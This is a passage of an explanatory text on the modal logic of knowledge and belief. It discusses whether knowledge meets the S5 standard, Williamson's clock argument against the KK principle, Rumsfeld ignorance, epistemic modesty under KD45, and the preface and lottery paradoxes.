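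Now let every atomic sentence be true at a and b and false at c. Then no sentence without K can distinguish a from b, because the same atomic sentences are true at both, and at each one Lena's beliefs leave open only that world. Since Kp is true at a and false at b, no sentence without K can define Kp. Whether Lena knows "heads" at b depends on c, but the belief arrow runs from c to b, not from b to c, and the truth of a B sentence at a world depends only on the worlds its arrows lead to.

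The requirement that a reduction add no laws of belief excludes definitions that work only by changing the logic of belief. Suppose we say that an agent knows p if it believes p, or if p is true and it believes not-p. At t, Lena would then know "heads", because she believes it, and also "tails", because it is true and she believes the opposite. But an agent that knows two things also knows their conjunction, so Lena would know a contradiction. By the definition, she would have to believe it, since it cannot be true. The definition gives the laws of S5 only because it rules out false beliefs. Adding a separate notion of justification does not help either, unless some axiom connects justification with belief.

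The reduction to true belief also works for every logic of knowledge weaker than S4.4, including S4.2. Halpern and colleagues take this to suggest that none of these is the true logic of knowledge, since nearly everyone agrees that a lucky guess is not knowledge. But a logic of knowledge can be correct without capturing everything about knowledge. Every theorem of S5 is true of Vera, who knows every truth, yet nobody rejects S5 because it doesn't imply that we are ignorant of some truths. Likewise, the laws of S4.2 hold for true belief but don't imply that knowledge is only true belief.

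Halpern and colleagues show that without strong belief, even S5 knowledge does not determine belief. If R_K is universal on two worlds, h and t, then R_B can link both worlds to h alone, to t alone, or to both. Strong belief excludes the first two relations, leaving only the one identical to R_K.

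## Whether knowledge meets the S5 standard

S5 allows an agent to be ignorant of almost anything except the extent of its own knowledge. Few people dispute factivity, so the debate over S5 concerns symmetry and transitivity, and critics have a separate counterexample to each.

### What S5 describes

The best case for S5 uses the same-evidence relation and takes evidence to be the agent's total state, including everything it has recorded or experienced. If the agent knows exactly what is true in every world where it is in that state, its knowledge obeys S5, as we saw.

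In a distributed system, an engineer who can survey all the system's possible runs ascribes S5 knowledge to a processor. "The processor knows that its message arrived" means that the message has arrived whenever, in any possible run, the processor has its present memory. The processor need not draw any conclusion or have a concept of knowledge. Negative introspection then holds automatically. If the message has not arrived in some run where the processor has this memory, the processor does not know that it arrived. This is true whenever the processor has this memory, so the processor also "knows" that it does not know.

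Game theorists assume that players, the knowers in their models, reason perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes axiom 5 as a closed world assumption, meaning that the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of its own information. For example, a card player who knows the rules and her own hand can list every deal she cannot exclude. If a claim is false in one of those deals, she knows that she does not know it.

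### The good case and the bad case

If we know that we have hands, the earlier brain-in-a-vat case is a counterexample to symmetry. A person with hands can rule out being a brain in a vat, but a brain in a vat cannot rule out being a person with hands.

An equivalence relation permits only two descriptions of this pair. If the cases leave each other open, the person in the good case does not know that she has hands. If neither leaves the other open, the brain knows that it is not in the good case, although nothing in its experience suggests this. Changing what counts as the agent's state does not help, because a state made up only of experiences gives the first result and a state that also includes having hands gives the second. A defender of S5 has to accept that we don't know we have hands, or anything else that a deceiver could fake.

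Misleading evidence has the same effect in everyday life. Suppose a usually reliable timetable convinces Ines that the last train has left, when it hasn't. She doesn't know that it has left, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know. The example can sound odd, because "Ines doesn't know that the last train has left" suggests that it has left. Schwarz explains that a logic of knowledge should ignore this suggestion, because if not-Kp implied p, an agent would know every falsehood.

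One reply is that S5 describes what a person's evidence guarantees, not ordinary knowledge, and that experiences do not guarantee that anyone has hands. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up S5 as an account of what people ordinarily call knowing.

Another reply is that S5 describes idealised agents. Perfect reasoning is not enough of an idealisation, because the brain in the vat may already have drawn every valid conclusion from its experiences. An ideal agent would also have to be safe from deception and know that it was, so the model would contain no bad cases. This assumption is reasonable for card players who know the rules and can trust their eyes, but it excludes the situations that made symmetry doubtful. Salow's reading of Lewis offers a compromise, on which negative introspection is not valid but still holds in every world the speakers are attending to, provided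 that subjects know what they believe.

### Hintikka's argument from gaining knowledge

Hintikka argues against symmetry that a situation where I know more is an alternative to my present one, but not the other way round, because the extra knowledge might exclude things that are possible as far as I know now. The earlier reply was that Nils knows he has not looked into the box, so a world where he has looked is not an alternative for him.

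In a review of Vincent Hendricks's book *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, Arló-Costa suggests that the argument fits partial descriptions better than complete worlds. Hintikka's own models used partial descriptions, which he called model sets. His rule was that whatever the agent knows in one description, it also knows in every alternative to that description. No rule carries the agent's ignorance over in the same way. Suppose one description includes only "Ines knows that it is raining" and another adds "Ines knows that it is cold". The longer description can be an alternative to the shorter one, but not vice versa.

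In a complete world, by contrast, Ines either knows that it is cold or does not, so the defender's reply applies. Hintikka's argument therefore needs independent reasons to think that negative introspection can fail, which the vat and timetable cases provide.

*A Lewisian Argument Against Using Equivalence Accessibility Relations* (Dragomir 2013) argues that accessibility can be asymmetric because people in one world may be unable to conceive of another. In 2000 BCE, people who explained fire by divine action probably could not conceive of a world made only of atoms, whereas we can conceive of a world like the one they imagined. But the truth rule treats every world that is not open as one the agent has ruled out. These people would therefore count as knowing that their world is not made only of atoms, just because the idea had never occurred to them.

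### A clock with twelve positions

The case against transitivity depends on the limits of perception, not on deception. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, imagines someone looking from a distance at an unmarked dial with a single hand. Suppose the hand can point to any of twelve positions, numbered like the hours. The viewer can exclude every position except the actual one and the two next to it. When the hand is at 3, she leaves open 2, 3 and 4.

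| Proposition about the hand | She knows it when the hand is at | She knows that she knows it when the hand is at |
|---|---|---|
| it is at 3 | no position | no position |
| it is at 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | no position |
| it is at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 |
| it is not at 9 | any position except 8, 9 and 10 | any position except 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 |

Let p be the proposition that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4. When the hand is at 3, p is true at every position she cannot rule out, so she knows p. When it is at 2 she cannot rule out 1, and when it is at 4 she cannot rule out 5, so she does not know p in either case. Kp is therefore true only when the hand is at exactly 3. Since she can never tell that the hand is at exactly 3, KKp is never true.

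The relation is symmetric, so the clock example is not an objection to axiom B. But axiom 5 fails, as does axiom 4. When the hand is at 4, she does not know p, but for all she knows the hand is at 3, in which case she would know p. So she does not know that she does not know p.

Some knowledge can be iterated several times. With the hand at 3, the viewer knows that it is not at 9. Each further K requires the hand to be one step further from 9, and 3 is six steps away, the maximum distance. "The hand is not at 9" is therefore still true with five Ks in front of it, but not with six.

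The viewer knows every logical consequence of what she knows, so her reasoning is not at fault. Real people reason less well, but as Williamson puts it, "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". Some defenders of KK make the weaker claim that anyone who knows p is in a position to know that they know it. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson replies that this claim fails too, because someone who cannot tell two situations apart is not in a position to know which one she is in.

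### Knowing what one probably does not know

We can also calculate the probability, on the viewer's evidence, that she knows p. Williamson takes her evidence to be everything she knows and treats all positions as equally likely before she looks. The probability of a proposition is then the share of open positions where it is true. With the hand at 3, she knows p, so p has probability 1. But Kp is true at only one of the three open positions, so the probability that she knows p is 1/3, even though she does know it.

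The probability can be much lower on a finer dial. If she cannot exclude positions up to h steps away, she leaves open 2h + 1 positions. The strongest proposition she knows is that the hand is at one of these positions. She knows this proposition at only one of them, so the probability that she knows it is 1/(2h + 1). If we divide each hour on the dial into 60 positions without changing her eyesight, h is 60 and the probability is 1/121. The probability is at most 1/121 wherever the hand is, so she also knows that it is this low, and knows that she knows this.

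These low figures apply to knowledge at the limit of her eyesight. When the hand on the original dial is at 3, there is a probability of 1 that she knows it is between 1 and 5. When the hand is at 2, that probability is 2/3.

The calculation also assumes that she knows her margin of error exactly. If she doesn't, the probability that she knows the strongest thing she knows about the hand's position may be higher. Williamson argues that this probability is still at most 1/2 if her margin is as likely to be below its actual value as above it.

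### Why a more detailed clock does not help

A defender of KK could object that the result depends on a simple model in which worlds differ only in the position of the hand. Williamson therefore lets worlds differ in any other way too, including how well the viewer sees, and makes five assumptions.

1. Every world has rotated counterparts, where the hand has turned through some angle and whatever depends on its position has changed to match.
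2. Among worlds that differ only by rotation, if the viewer leaves one open, she also leaves open any that are at least as close to her own.
3. Rotating two worlds by the same angle does not affect whether one leaves the other open.
4. In some realistic world z, the viewer can exclude at least one position of the hand.
5. In z, some rotation is too small for her to detect, so she leaves open the world it produces.

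Suppose the evidence relation is transitive. Choose a rotation, no larger than the undetectable one, that takes the hand from its position in z to the excluded position when repeated some number of times. By assumptions 2 and 5, z leaves open the world one rotation away. By assumption 3, that world leaves open the next one, and so on. By transitivity, z leaves open the last world, where the hand is at the excluded position. This contradicts assumption 4, so the relation is not transitive.

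KK fails in z itself, not only in some far-fetched world. In z the viewer knows that the hand is not at the excluded position. She cannot have as many levels of this knowledge as the chain has steps, so at some level she knows something without knowing that she knows it.

The assumptions allow her to see better in some parts of the dial, such as near 12 and 6, as long as the frame also contains worlds where this bias has turned along with the hand. They also add no general law of knowledge. Williamson proves that any sentence that fails on some reflexive frame also fails on a reflexive frame that meets all five assumptions. To construct this frame, we pair each world of the original frame with each position of a clock hand. One pair leaves another open when its world leaves the other's world open and its hand position leaves the other's hand position open.

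If we keep transitivity and assumptions 2 and 3, a reflexive relation has only two possible forms among worlds that differ only by rotation. In Nils's relation, each world leaves open all the others, so the viewer can tell none of them apart. In Vera's, each world leaves open only itself, so the viewer can tell them all apart. A defender of KK therefore has to reject one of the assumptions.

### Defences of the KK principle

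Hintikka accepted KK, but for a very demanding concept of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. Suppose that knowing p requires evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing p. If your evidence left open the possibility that you don't know p, further inquiry might reveal that you don't, which would be a reason to stop believing it. So evidence this strong must also rule out your not knowing p. Hintikka thought many philosophers used this concept, but he criticised it because it makes further inquiry into anything we know pointless.

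Externalists, who think that a belief can count as knowledge because of facts its holder cannot discover by reflection, tend to reject KK. One of their examples is a nervous examinee who thinks he is guessing the answers to history questions but actually remembers them from lessons he has forgotten having. Externalists can say that he knows the answers without knowing that he does, but internalists can deny that he knows them. But several recent defenders of KK are themselves broadly externalist.

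Daniel Greco and Stalnaker, whose views Williamson criticises, understand knowledge as information that reaches the agent when conditions are normal. Schwarz's version of this view shows why it supports KK. A belief state indicates p if conditions are normal and, in every world where conditions are normal, being in that state implies p. The second requirement concerns all worlds, so if it holds in one world, it holds in all of them. The state therefore indicates p in every normal world where the agent is in it, so it also indicates that it indicates p.

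To apply this to the clock, let each world specify where the hand is and where it appears to be. Conditions are normal when the two positions are at most one apart. Suppose the hand is at 3 and appears to be at 3. The viewer leaves open the three normal worlds with the same appearance, where the hand is at 2, 3 or 4. She would leave open the same three worlds in each of them, so she knows p and knows that she knows it. If the hand appears to be at 3 but is at 9, conditions are abnormal and she leaves open all twelve positions. She does not know p, but she leaves open normal worlds where she would know it, so she does not know that she does not know p. Axiom 4 is valid on this account, and axiom 5 fails only when conditions are abnormal.

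Suppose the hand is at 3 and appears to the viewer to be at 3. The dispute is over whether she rules out the world where it is at 4 and appears to be at 4. Williamson thinks she may not, because that world differs from hers by a rotation she cannot detect. Greco and Stalnaker's account implies that she does, because she always knows exactly what state she is in. In reply to other critics, Williamson points out that things can appear to us in different ways that we cannot tell apart. A person's total state also includes her exact blood pressure, but she still has to measure it to know what it is.

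Williamson also objects that what counts as normal can change. Just after it became normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. If each world has its own standard of normality, the argument for KK depends on "normally p" implying "normally, normally p", and this example casts doubt on that implication.

Nilanjan Das and Salow defend KK by arguing that someone who knows p can use that knowledge as her basis for believing that she knows p. A belief formed on this basis cannot be false, so it should count as knowledge. Williamson replies that having the same basis is an equivalence relation. On the clock, it would therefore have to hold between all the worlds that differ only by rotation, or between none of them. But when we assess the viewer's belief, we should consider what she would have believed if the hand had turned by one degree, but not if it had turned by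 180. Similarity between bases can make this distinction, but it is not transitive, so the argument no longer supports KK.

Kevin Dorst argues that if KK failed, people could know very strange conditionals. When the hand is at 3, the only positions the viewer leaves open where she does not know p are 2 and 4, and p is true at both. She should therefore be able to assert, "If I don't know that the hand is between 2 and 4, then it is between 2 and 4," which sounds absurd. KK offers an explanation for this, since it implies that someone who knows p never leaves open that she doesn't know it.

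Another of Williamson's arguments requires knowledge to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Suppose someone is freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. By noon she feels hot. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, since otherwise her belief could easily have been false. So if she knew that she felt cold whenever she felt cold, she would still feel cold at noon. Since she doesn't, at some moment she feels cold without knowing it. We can also gain or lose knowledge gradually, so the same argument applies to knowing that we know.

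Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reject the safety requirement. In an example quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows that the water he is drinking is pure, although the person next to him would have poisoned it if she had lost a lottery, which she almost did. This reply does not answer the clock argument, which concerns what the viewer can tell apart, not what could easily have been false.

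KK also matters for the surprise examination paradox. A teacher promises an exam that will surprise the pupils. The pupils reason that it cannot be on the last day of term, because they would expect it the evening before. With the last day excluded, the same reasoning excludes the day before, and so on for every day. Each step requires the pupils to know that the previous step works, so excluding many days requires many levels of knowledge. If the pupils lack the higher levels, as in the clock example, the reasoning fails after excluding a few days. A defender of KK needs another explanation of where it goes wrong.

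### Wójcik's proposal

Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, regards improbable knowing as paradoxical. Suppose an action is rational exactly when the agent knows p. If the agent knows p improbably, the action is rational even though the agent's evidence makes it almost certain that the action is not rational. Wójcik avoids this by restoring axiom 4 and reading K as potential knowledge. Potential knowledge includes what an agent could find out by a procedure within its abilities. In finite models where all worlds are equally likely beforehand, Wójcik proves that if R is reflexive and transitive, an agent knows p exactly when the probability that it knows p is 1.

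To model actual knowledge, Wójcik adds awareness, as Fagin and Halpern did. Wójcik then proves the same result by also assuming that anything the agent is aware of, it is aware of in every world it leaves open.

The theorem does not conflict with Williamson's results, since he also traces improbable knowing to the failure of transitivity. It is still disputed whether the clock viewer's knowledge can satisfy axiom 4. From where she stands, she has no way to determine whether the hand is at 3 or 4. If we let her walk up to the dial, she can find out exactly where the hand is, so she potentially knows everything about its position, but this no longer describes what she can learn from a distance.

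### What S4 and S4.4 allow

S4 drops negative introspection, and S4.4 restores it for true propositions by adding axiom 0.4 to S4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Franz von Kutschera as a supporter of S4.4 for knowledge. It also lists Lenzen as a supporter of S4.2 and van der Hoek as a supporter of S4.3, two systems that lie between S4 and S4.4.

| What happens | S5 | S4.4 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
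| Someone fails to know a falsehood and does not know that she fails | ruled out | allowed | allowed |
| Someone fails to know a truth and does not know that she fails | ruled out | ruled out | allowed |
| Someone knows p but does not know that she knows it | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The first row covers Ines, who doesn't know that the last train has left, because it hasn't. The second covers the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous, where someone has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. Schwarz describes a person looking at the only real barn in a valley full of fakes. She has a justified true belief that it is a barn, but many philosophers think that she doesn't know this, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. She is unaware of the fakes, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know. The case violates axiom 0.4 for knowledge, but it fits the earlier result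 that the laws of S4.4 hold for true belief, since her belief is true.

Even for Ines's case, S4.4 works only in the simplest version. Suppose the train is waiting at platform 1, but for all she knows it is at platform 2. Consider the proposition that the train has left or is at platform 1. This is true, but she does not know it, because she leaves open that the train is at platform 2. She also leaves open that the train has left, in which case she would have known the proposition. So she does not know that she does not know this truth, contrary to axiom 0.4. In general, the axiom allows a misled person to leave open only one world where she is misled, namely her own, whereas S4 has no such restriction.

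The clock case is a counterexample to all three logics. If the clock and vat cases both succeed, we must give up axioms 4, 5 and B, which leaves KT, the logic of all reflexive frames. Williamson's construction with pairs of worlds and clock positions shows that KT is also exactly the logic of the reflexive frames that meet his five assumptions.

### Ignorance that goes unnoticed

Without axiom 5, we can distinguish ignorance that an agent knows about from ignorance that it doesn't. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan 2025) builds on Kit Fine's definitions. An agent is ignorant whether p, written Ip, if it knows neither p nor not-p. An agent is Rumsfeld ignorant of p if it is ignorant whether p but does not know that it is. An agent is second-order ignorant, written IIp, if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. Rumsfeld ignorance is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence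 secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".

S5 rules out Rumsfeld ignorance, because an S5 agent that knows neither p nor not-p knows that it knows neither. At t, Hal is Rumsfeld ignorant of which side is up. He does not know that he is ignorant, because he considers h possible, and at h he would know which side is up.

Nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant of a particular p. To know this, they would have to know that they are ignorant whether p, so they would have noticed their ignorance. This argument needs only factivity. Fine also proved a more surprising result for S4, that nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant whether p. Suppose an agent knows this at w. By factivity it is true at w, so w leaves open some world u where the agent knows whether p. By KK, the agent at u also knows that it knows whether p, so it is not second-order ignorant there. Since w leaves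 u open, the agent does not know at w that it is second-order ignorant, which contradicts the assumption.

On the clock, where KK fails, this kind of knowledge is possible. Let p again be the proposition that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4. The viewer is ignorant whether p when the hand is at 1, 2, 4 or 5. She is second-order ignorant from 12 clockwise to 6, because at each of those positions she leaves open some positions where she is ignorant whether p and some where she isn't. So when the hand is at 3, she knows p and also knows that she does not know whether she knows whether p.

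In S4, Rumsfeld ignorance and second-order ignorance always occur together. Fan separates them with two relations, one for being ignorant and a more inclusive one for knowing about the ignorance. This would suit someone who thinks that ignorance is the lack of a true belief but that noticing it takes knowledge. If both relations are reflexive and transitive, second-order ignorance still implies Rumsfeld ignorance, but not the other way round. No one can know that they are in either state, still.

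Fine's result for S4 extends to lists of questions. Suppose a reliable psychologist tells Ines that she is Rumsfeld ignorant about at least one of ten questions, without telling her which. If knowledge obeys S4, she cannot know this. If she did, she would leave open a world where she knows the answer to one of the questions she is Rumsfeld ignorant about. By KK, she would know that answer in every world open from there. She would still have to be Rumsfeld ignorant about another question in that world, so we can repeat the step until none of the ten is left. By transitivity, the last world in this series is open from the first, and what the psychologist said is false there, so Ines does not know it. She can still know that it was true before she heard it.

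## Whether rational belief meets the KD45 standard

Ines, who wrongly thinks that the last train has left, is a counterexample to negative introspection for knowledge but not for belief. Whether she knows that the train has left depends partly on the train, and the timetable has misled her about that, but whether she believes it depends only on her state of mind, which would be the same if the train had left. She can be right that she believes it. Similarly, a brain in a vat is wrong about having hands but can be right about believing that it has them. Limited eyesight need not violate KD45 either, since belief obeyed KD45 in Goodman and Salow's models even when knowledge required a margin for error.

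KD45 also has a natural interpretation as a logic of belief with probability 1, for which it is sound and complete according to *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*. If p and q each have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and p and not-p cannot both have probability 1. The introspection axioms hold if the agent is also certain of its own probabilities. The word "believe" sometimes has this strong sense, as in Bjorndahl and Özgün's example of someone who says they believe that nothing travels faster than light.

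### Believing that one is sometimes wrong

Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, argues that human history gives us good inductive evidence that some of our present rational beliefs are false, though we cannot say which. To believe this is to be epistemically modest. In symbols, with ∃p for "there is a proposition p such that", modesty is

B∃p(Bp ∧ not-p)

In the usual semantics, ∃p ranges over all sets of worlds in the model, so a KD45 agent cannot be modest. Suppose it is modest at w. By seriality, R(w) contains some world v, and at v the agent has a false belief p. Since the agent believes p at v, p is true throughout R(v). But v is in R(w), so on a KD45 frame it is also in R(v). Then p is true at v, which is a contradiction. The proof needs only consistency and the principle B(Bp → p), which we derived earlier from axiom 5. The same reasoning shows that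 the agent believes that all its beliefs are true.

This result is unwelcome but coherent. *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification* gives axioms for KD45 with the usual quantifiers and shows that the logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can test whether any given sentence is a theorem.

Arthur Prior noticed that, on any semantics, anyone who believes that they have a false belief must be right about that. If they were wrong, all their beliefs would be true, including this one, and so one of them would be false. Any logic that makes this kind of modesty a law must therefore also make it a law that the agent has a false belief.

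Steinsvold offers two ways to combine modesty with KD45. One keeps the truth rule for belief and changes the rule for the quantifier ∃p. "There is a p such that ..." is then true at a world if the rest of the sentence is true at some world, possibly in a different KD45 model, that matches the first world apart from p. Two worlds match apart from p if they agree on all other atomic sentences and every world open from either one matches, apart from p, some world open from the other.

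For example, suppose that Vera at world h leaves open only h. Suppose also that a world x leaves open only y, that y leaves open only itself, and that every atomic sentence other than p has the same truth value at x and y as at h. Then h matches x apart from p. If p is true at y and false at x, the agent at x falsely believes p. The sentence "There is a p that Vera believes and that is false" is therefore true at h, although no set of worlds in her own model is a proposition she falsely believes.

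On this semantics, the agent still believes, for each p, that if it believes p, then p is true. But it no longer believes that all its beliefs are true. The drawback is that a sentence in which quantifiers bind all the letters has the same truth value at every world of every KD45 model. Every agent, even Vera, therefore has a false belief and is undecided about something. Steinsvold defends this by describing modesty as an accurate view of one's own limitations, so an agent that always has a false belief should always believe that it does.

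The other semantics restores the usual quantifier and changes the truth rule. There are infinitely many worlds, and the agent believes p when p is true at all but finitely many of them. If p and q each fail at only finitely many worlds, so does their conjunction, so the agent believes the conjunction of any two of its beliefs. A proposition and its negation cannot both fail at only finitely many worlds, so beliefs are consistent. The agent has the same beliefs at every world, so introspection holds as well. For any world w, the proposition that w is not the actual world fails only at w, so the agent believes it everywhere, including at w, where it is false. The agent therefore has a false belief at every world, and since this is true at every world, the agent also believes that it has a false belief.

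No relation R can represent these beliefs, because the agent rules out every world. Baltag and colleagues object that such an agent always believes something false. Steinsvold replies that this follows from modesty, by Prior's argument. It is harder to explain why a rational person would believe, of each complete description of the world, that it is false. Steinsvold suggests that such descriptions may be incoherent or too improbable to take seriously, but finds the semantics with the new quantifier more straightforward.

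*KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers* (Dekker 2023) proves Steinsvold's conjecture that the two semantics validate exactly the same sentences, and gives a complete set of axioms for them. One axiom implies that for any sentence there is a false proposition that the agent believes to be equivalent to it. If the sentence is a tautology, the agent believes the false proposition too, so modesty follows.

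Both semantics keep the rule that an agent believes the conjunction of any two of its beliefs, and so of any finite number of them. The agent believes that it is wrong about something, but if we list a thousand of its beliefs, it believes that everything on the list is true.

### A hundred claims at 99 per cent

Suppose an author has checked each of the 100 claims in her book and gives each a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It seems reasonable for her to believe each claim and still apologise in the preface for the errors that remain. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Without independence, the probability that all the claims are true could be as high as 0.99, if they were all true or all false together, or as low as 0, if exactly one had to be false.

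A fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner is a case of that last kind. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, and so does the same claim about every other ticket, but these claims cannot all be true. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose is certain to be wrong about one, whereas the author might be lucky and have made no mistakes.

Suppose it is rational to believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.99. The lottery player then believes 100 claims that cannot all be true together at any world compatible with the rules. If the truth rule held, R(w) would be empty and she would believe everything. Her beliefs still satisfy axiom D, since p and not-p cannot both have a probability above one half. Any 99 beliefs at this threshold are jointly consistent, because their probabilities of being false add up to at most 0.99.

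The cases challenge the step from believing p and believing q to believing their conjunction. That step comes from the truth rule, so dropping D, 4 or 5 would not remove it. Raising the threshold does not help unless we raise it to 1, since a lottery with 1,000 tickets causes the same problem at 0.999. The author's case produces a conflict only if her book makes enough claims. With 100 claims, the probability that the book contains a mistake is 0.63, so at a threshold of 0.99 she has no opinion about whether it does. With 459 claims, the probability passes 0.99, so she believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

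If belief is certainty, neither case is a counterexample, because the author is not certain of her claims and the player is not certain that any ticket will lose. But KD45 then covers very little of what people ordinarily believe. KD45 could also be defended as a norm that real people may fail to meet, but it would then require the author either to believe a conjunction that is probably false or to give up claims she has carefully checked. If B stands for implicit belief, closure is true by definition, but the author then implicitly believes that her book has no mistakes, which she thinks unlikely. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, mention preface cases as a reason to doubt that rational belief is closed under logical consequence.

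### Being wrong about one's own beliefs

That paper is mainly about epistemic akrasia, which includes believing something while believing it is irrational to do so. In several of its examples, people are akratic because they are wrong about what they believe.

- A baseball fan is 79% confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and she knows that this is how confident she is. She thinks that 75% confidence is enough for belief, but in fact belief requires 80%. She therefore believes that she has a belief which she does not have, contrary to axiom 5.
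- Someone who has read Plato concludes that knowledge excludes belief. He knows that his spouse is a good person, so he takes himself not to believe it. In fact knowledge implies belief, so he believes it while believing that he does not, contrary to axiom 4.

Hawthorne and colleagues argue that neither person is irrational, because each has made an innocent mistake about what belief is.

A defender of KD45 might reply that the fan implicitly believes that she lacks the belief. If, in every possible world, belief requires 80% confidence, then "I am 79% confident" entails "I do not believe it", and she believes the first. But she also believes that 75% is enough, which is then true in no possible world, so R(w) is empty and she implicitly believes everything. Negative introspection then holds, but consistency fails. The same difficulty arises for the reader of Plato, who believes a theory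 of knowledge that is true in no possible world.

In another of their examples, someone is mistaken about what she believes, and no theory is involved. An oracle tells her that rationality requires her to believe p if she does believe it, and forbids her to believe p if she does not. She thinks that she believes p, so she concludes that she ought to. But people are not perfectly reliable about their own minds, and she does not in fact believe p. A serial relation can represent her, so implicit belief does not explain the case away.

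If KD45 is a norm, someone who is mistaken about their own beliefs falls short of it. Steinsvold compares the idealised agents of formal epistemology to the lines and planes of geometry, which are useful although nothing matches them exactly. Hawthorne and colleagues compare the mistake to a failure of eyesight, which is not a failure of rationality. Treating KD45 as a norm therefore assumes that being rational includes being right about one's own mind, which their examples call into question.

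### Evidence that does not reveal what it entails

Even someone who reasons perfectly may violate axiom 4 if her beliefs have to match her evidence. The principle of positive access holds that if your evidence entails p, your evidence also entails that it does. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) presents a version of Williamson's clock argument against this principle. Suppose the most your evidence entails about the position of a clock's hand is that it lies between a and b, inclusive. Suppose your evidence also entails that if the hand is exactly at b, your evidence does not entail that the hand is no further than b.

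1. Your evidence entails that the hand is no further than b.
2. By positive access, your evidence entails that it entails this.
3. Combined with the conditional, this entails that the hand is not at b.
4. But the range included b, so your evidence does not entail that. Positive access therefore fails.

The 2018 draft treats evidence as always true, but no step in the proof relies on this. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2019) assumes only that evidence is consistent, which makes the evidence relation serial. The argument therefore still works under this weaker assumption. If people should believe exactly what their evidence entails, rational belief can violate axiom 4. Gallow notes that Salow and Stalnaker keep positive access and instead deny that the evidence entails the conditional about b.

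A smaller clock, whose hand has four equally likely positions, gives a numerical example. A glance rules out only the position opposite the actual one, so when the hand is at 2, your evidence is that it is not at 4. Gallow allows for people misreading their evidence. They respond correctly 80% of the time, as if the hand were one position clockwise 10% of the time, and as if it were one position anticlockwise the other 10%.

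Gallow then works out which way of revising opinions has the highest expected accuracy. After responding to the evidence "not at 4", you should be certain that the hand is not at 4 and 80% confident that it is at 2, with 10% each for 1 and 3. But you should be only 66% confident that you responded this way. The probability of this response is 0.8 if the hand is at 2 and 0.1 if it is at 1 or 3, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66. If you had responded in any other way, you would not be certain that the hand is not at 4. So you are certain that the hand is not at 4, but you are not certain that you are certain of it, and axiom 4 therefore fails for belief as certainty.

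A defender of KD45 can reply that people also get evidence about their own responses. Gallow explains this reply with a ball hidden under one of three cups. If you peek under a cup, you might learn that the ball is not under cup 1, or that it is not under cup 2. Both are true if the ball is under cup 3, so the two pieces of evidence overlap and do not divide the worlds into cells. But if you also learn which of the two you have become certain of, your total evidence in one case excludes every world where you are in the other, so the overlap disappears and the worlds divide into cells again.

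In the clock example, this extra evidence would raise your confidence about how you responded from 66% to 100% and leave the probabilities for the hand at 80%, 10% and 10%. You would know what you believe but still be unsure what your evidence was, so you would also be unsure whether you had responded to it correctly. In *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, Schwarz finds this link between limited access to evidence and doubts about one's own rationality puzzling at first but thinks it makes sense. So uncertainty about evidence violates axiom 4 for belief only if people are also uncertain how they responded to it.

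### Stalnaker's system without the KK principle

Stalnaker's system assumes positive introspection for knowledge (KK), which the clock argument is meant to refute. If we give up KK, the effect on belief depends on which of the system's other assumptions we keep. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* compares two versions of the system that are equivalent only if knowledge satisfies KK.

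If we drop KK but keep Stalnaker's principles linking knowledge and belief, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45. The introspection axioms for belief follow as before, without KK, and the paper shows that closure under conjunction does not need KK either. Someone can therefore know something without knowing that they know it while their beliefs meet the whole KD45 standard, and we can still interpret those beliefs as having probability 1.

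The other version drops the linking principles and keeps only the definition of Bp as MKp, factivity, and the axiom MKp → KMp. Belief then no longer has to be closed under conjunction, as this model shows.

| World | Worlds open from it | True there | What the agent knows there |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c | p and q | neither p nor q |
| b | b, d | p only | p |
| c | c, d | q only | q |
| d | d | p and q | p and q |

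At a, the agent leaves open b and c. It knows p at b and q at c, so at a it believes p and believes q. But it knows the conjunction only at d, which is not open from a, so at a it does not believe the conjunction. With KK, the relation would be transitive, d would be open from a, and the agent would believe the conjunction too. A belief operator of this kind is called non-normal, and no relation for B can represent it using the truth rule.

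Both introspection axioms can also fail in this version, but the agent still never believes "p, but I do not believe p". To believe it, the agent would have to leave open a world where it knows both halves. Because knowledge is factive, the agent in that world leaves that same world open. It knows p there, so MKp is true there, which means it believes p. The second half is then false in that world, so the agent cannot know it there. A complete set of axioms for this logic of belief needs an infinite series of similar restrictions.

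The paper shows that this version does not suit the author and the lottery player, who believe whatever is sufficiently probable, even though it does not require beliefs to be closed under conjunction. Suppose 100 people apply to a company that will hire exactly two of them. The logic allows an agent to believe of each applicant that the company will hire them, because any two of these beliefs could be true together. But the applicants' probabilities of being hired add up to 2, so at least one applicant has at most a 2% chance. The agent believes that the company will hire this person, and does not believe that it won't, although the probability that it won't is at least 98%.
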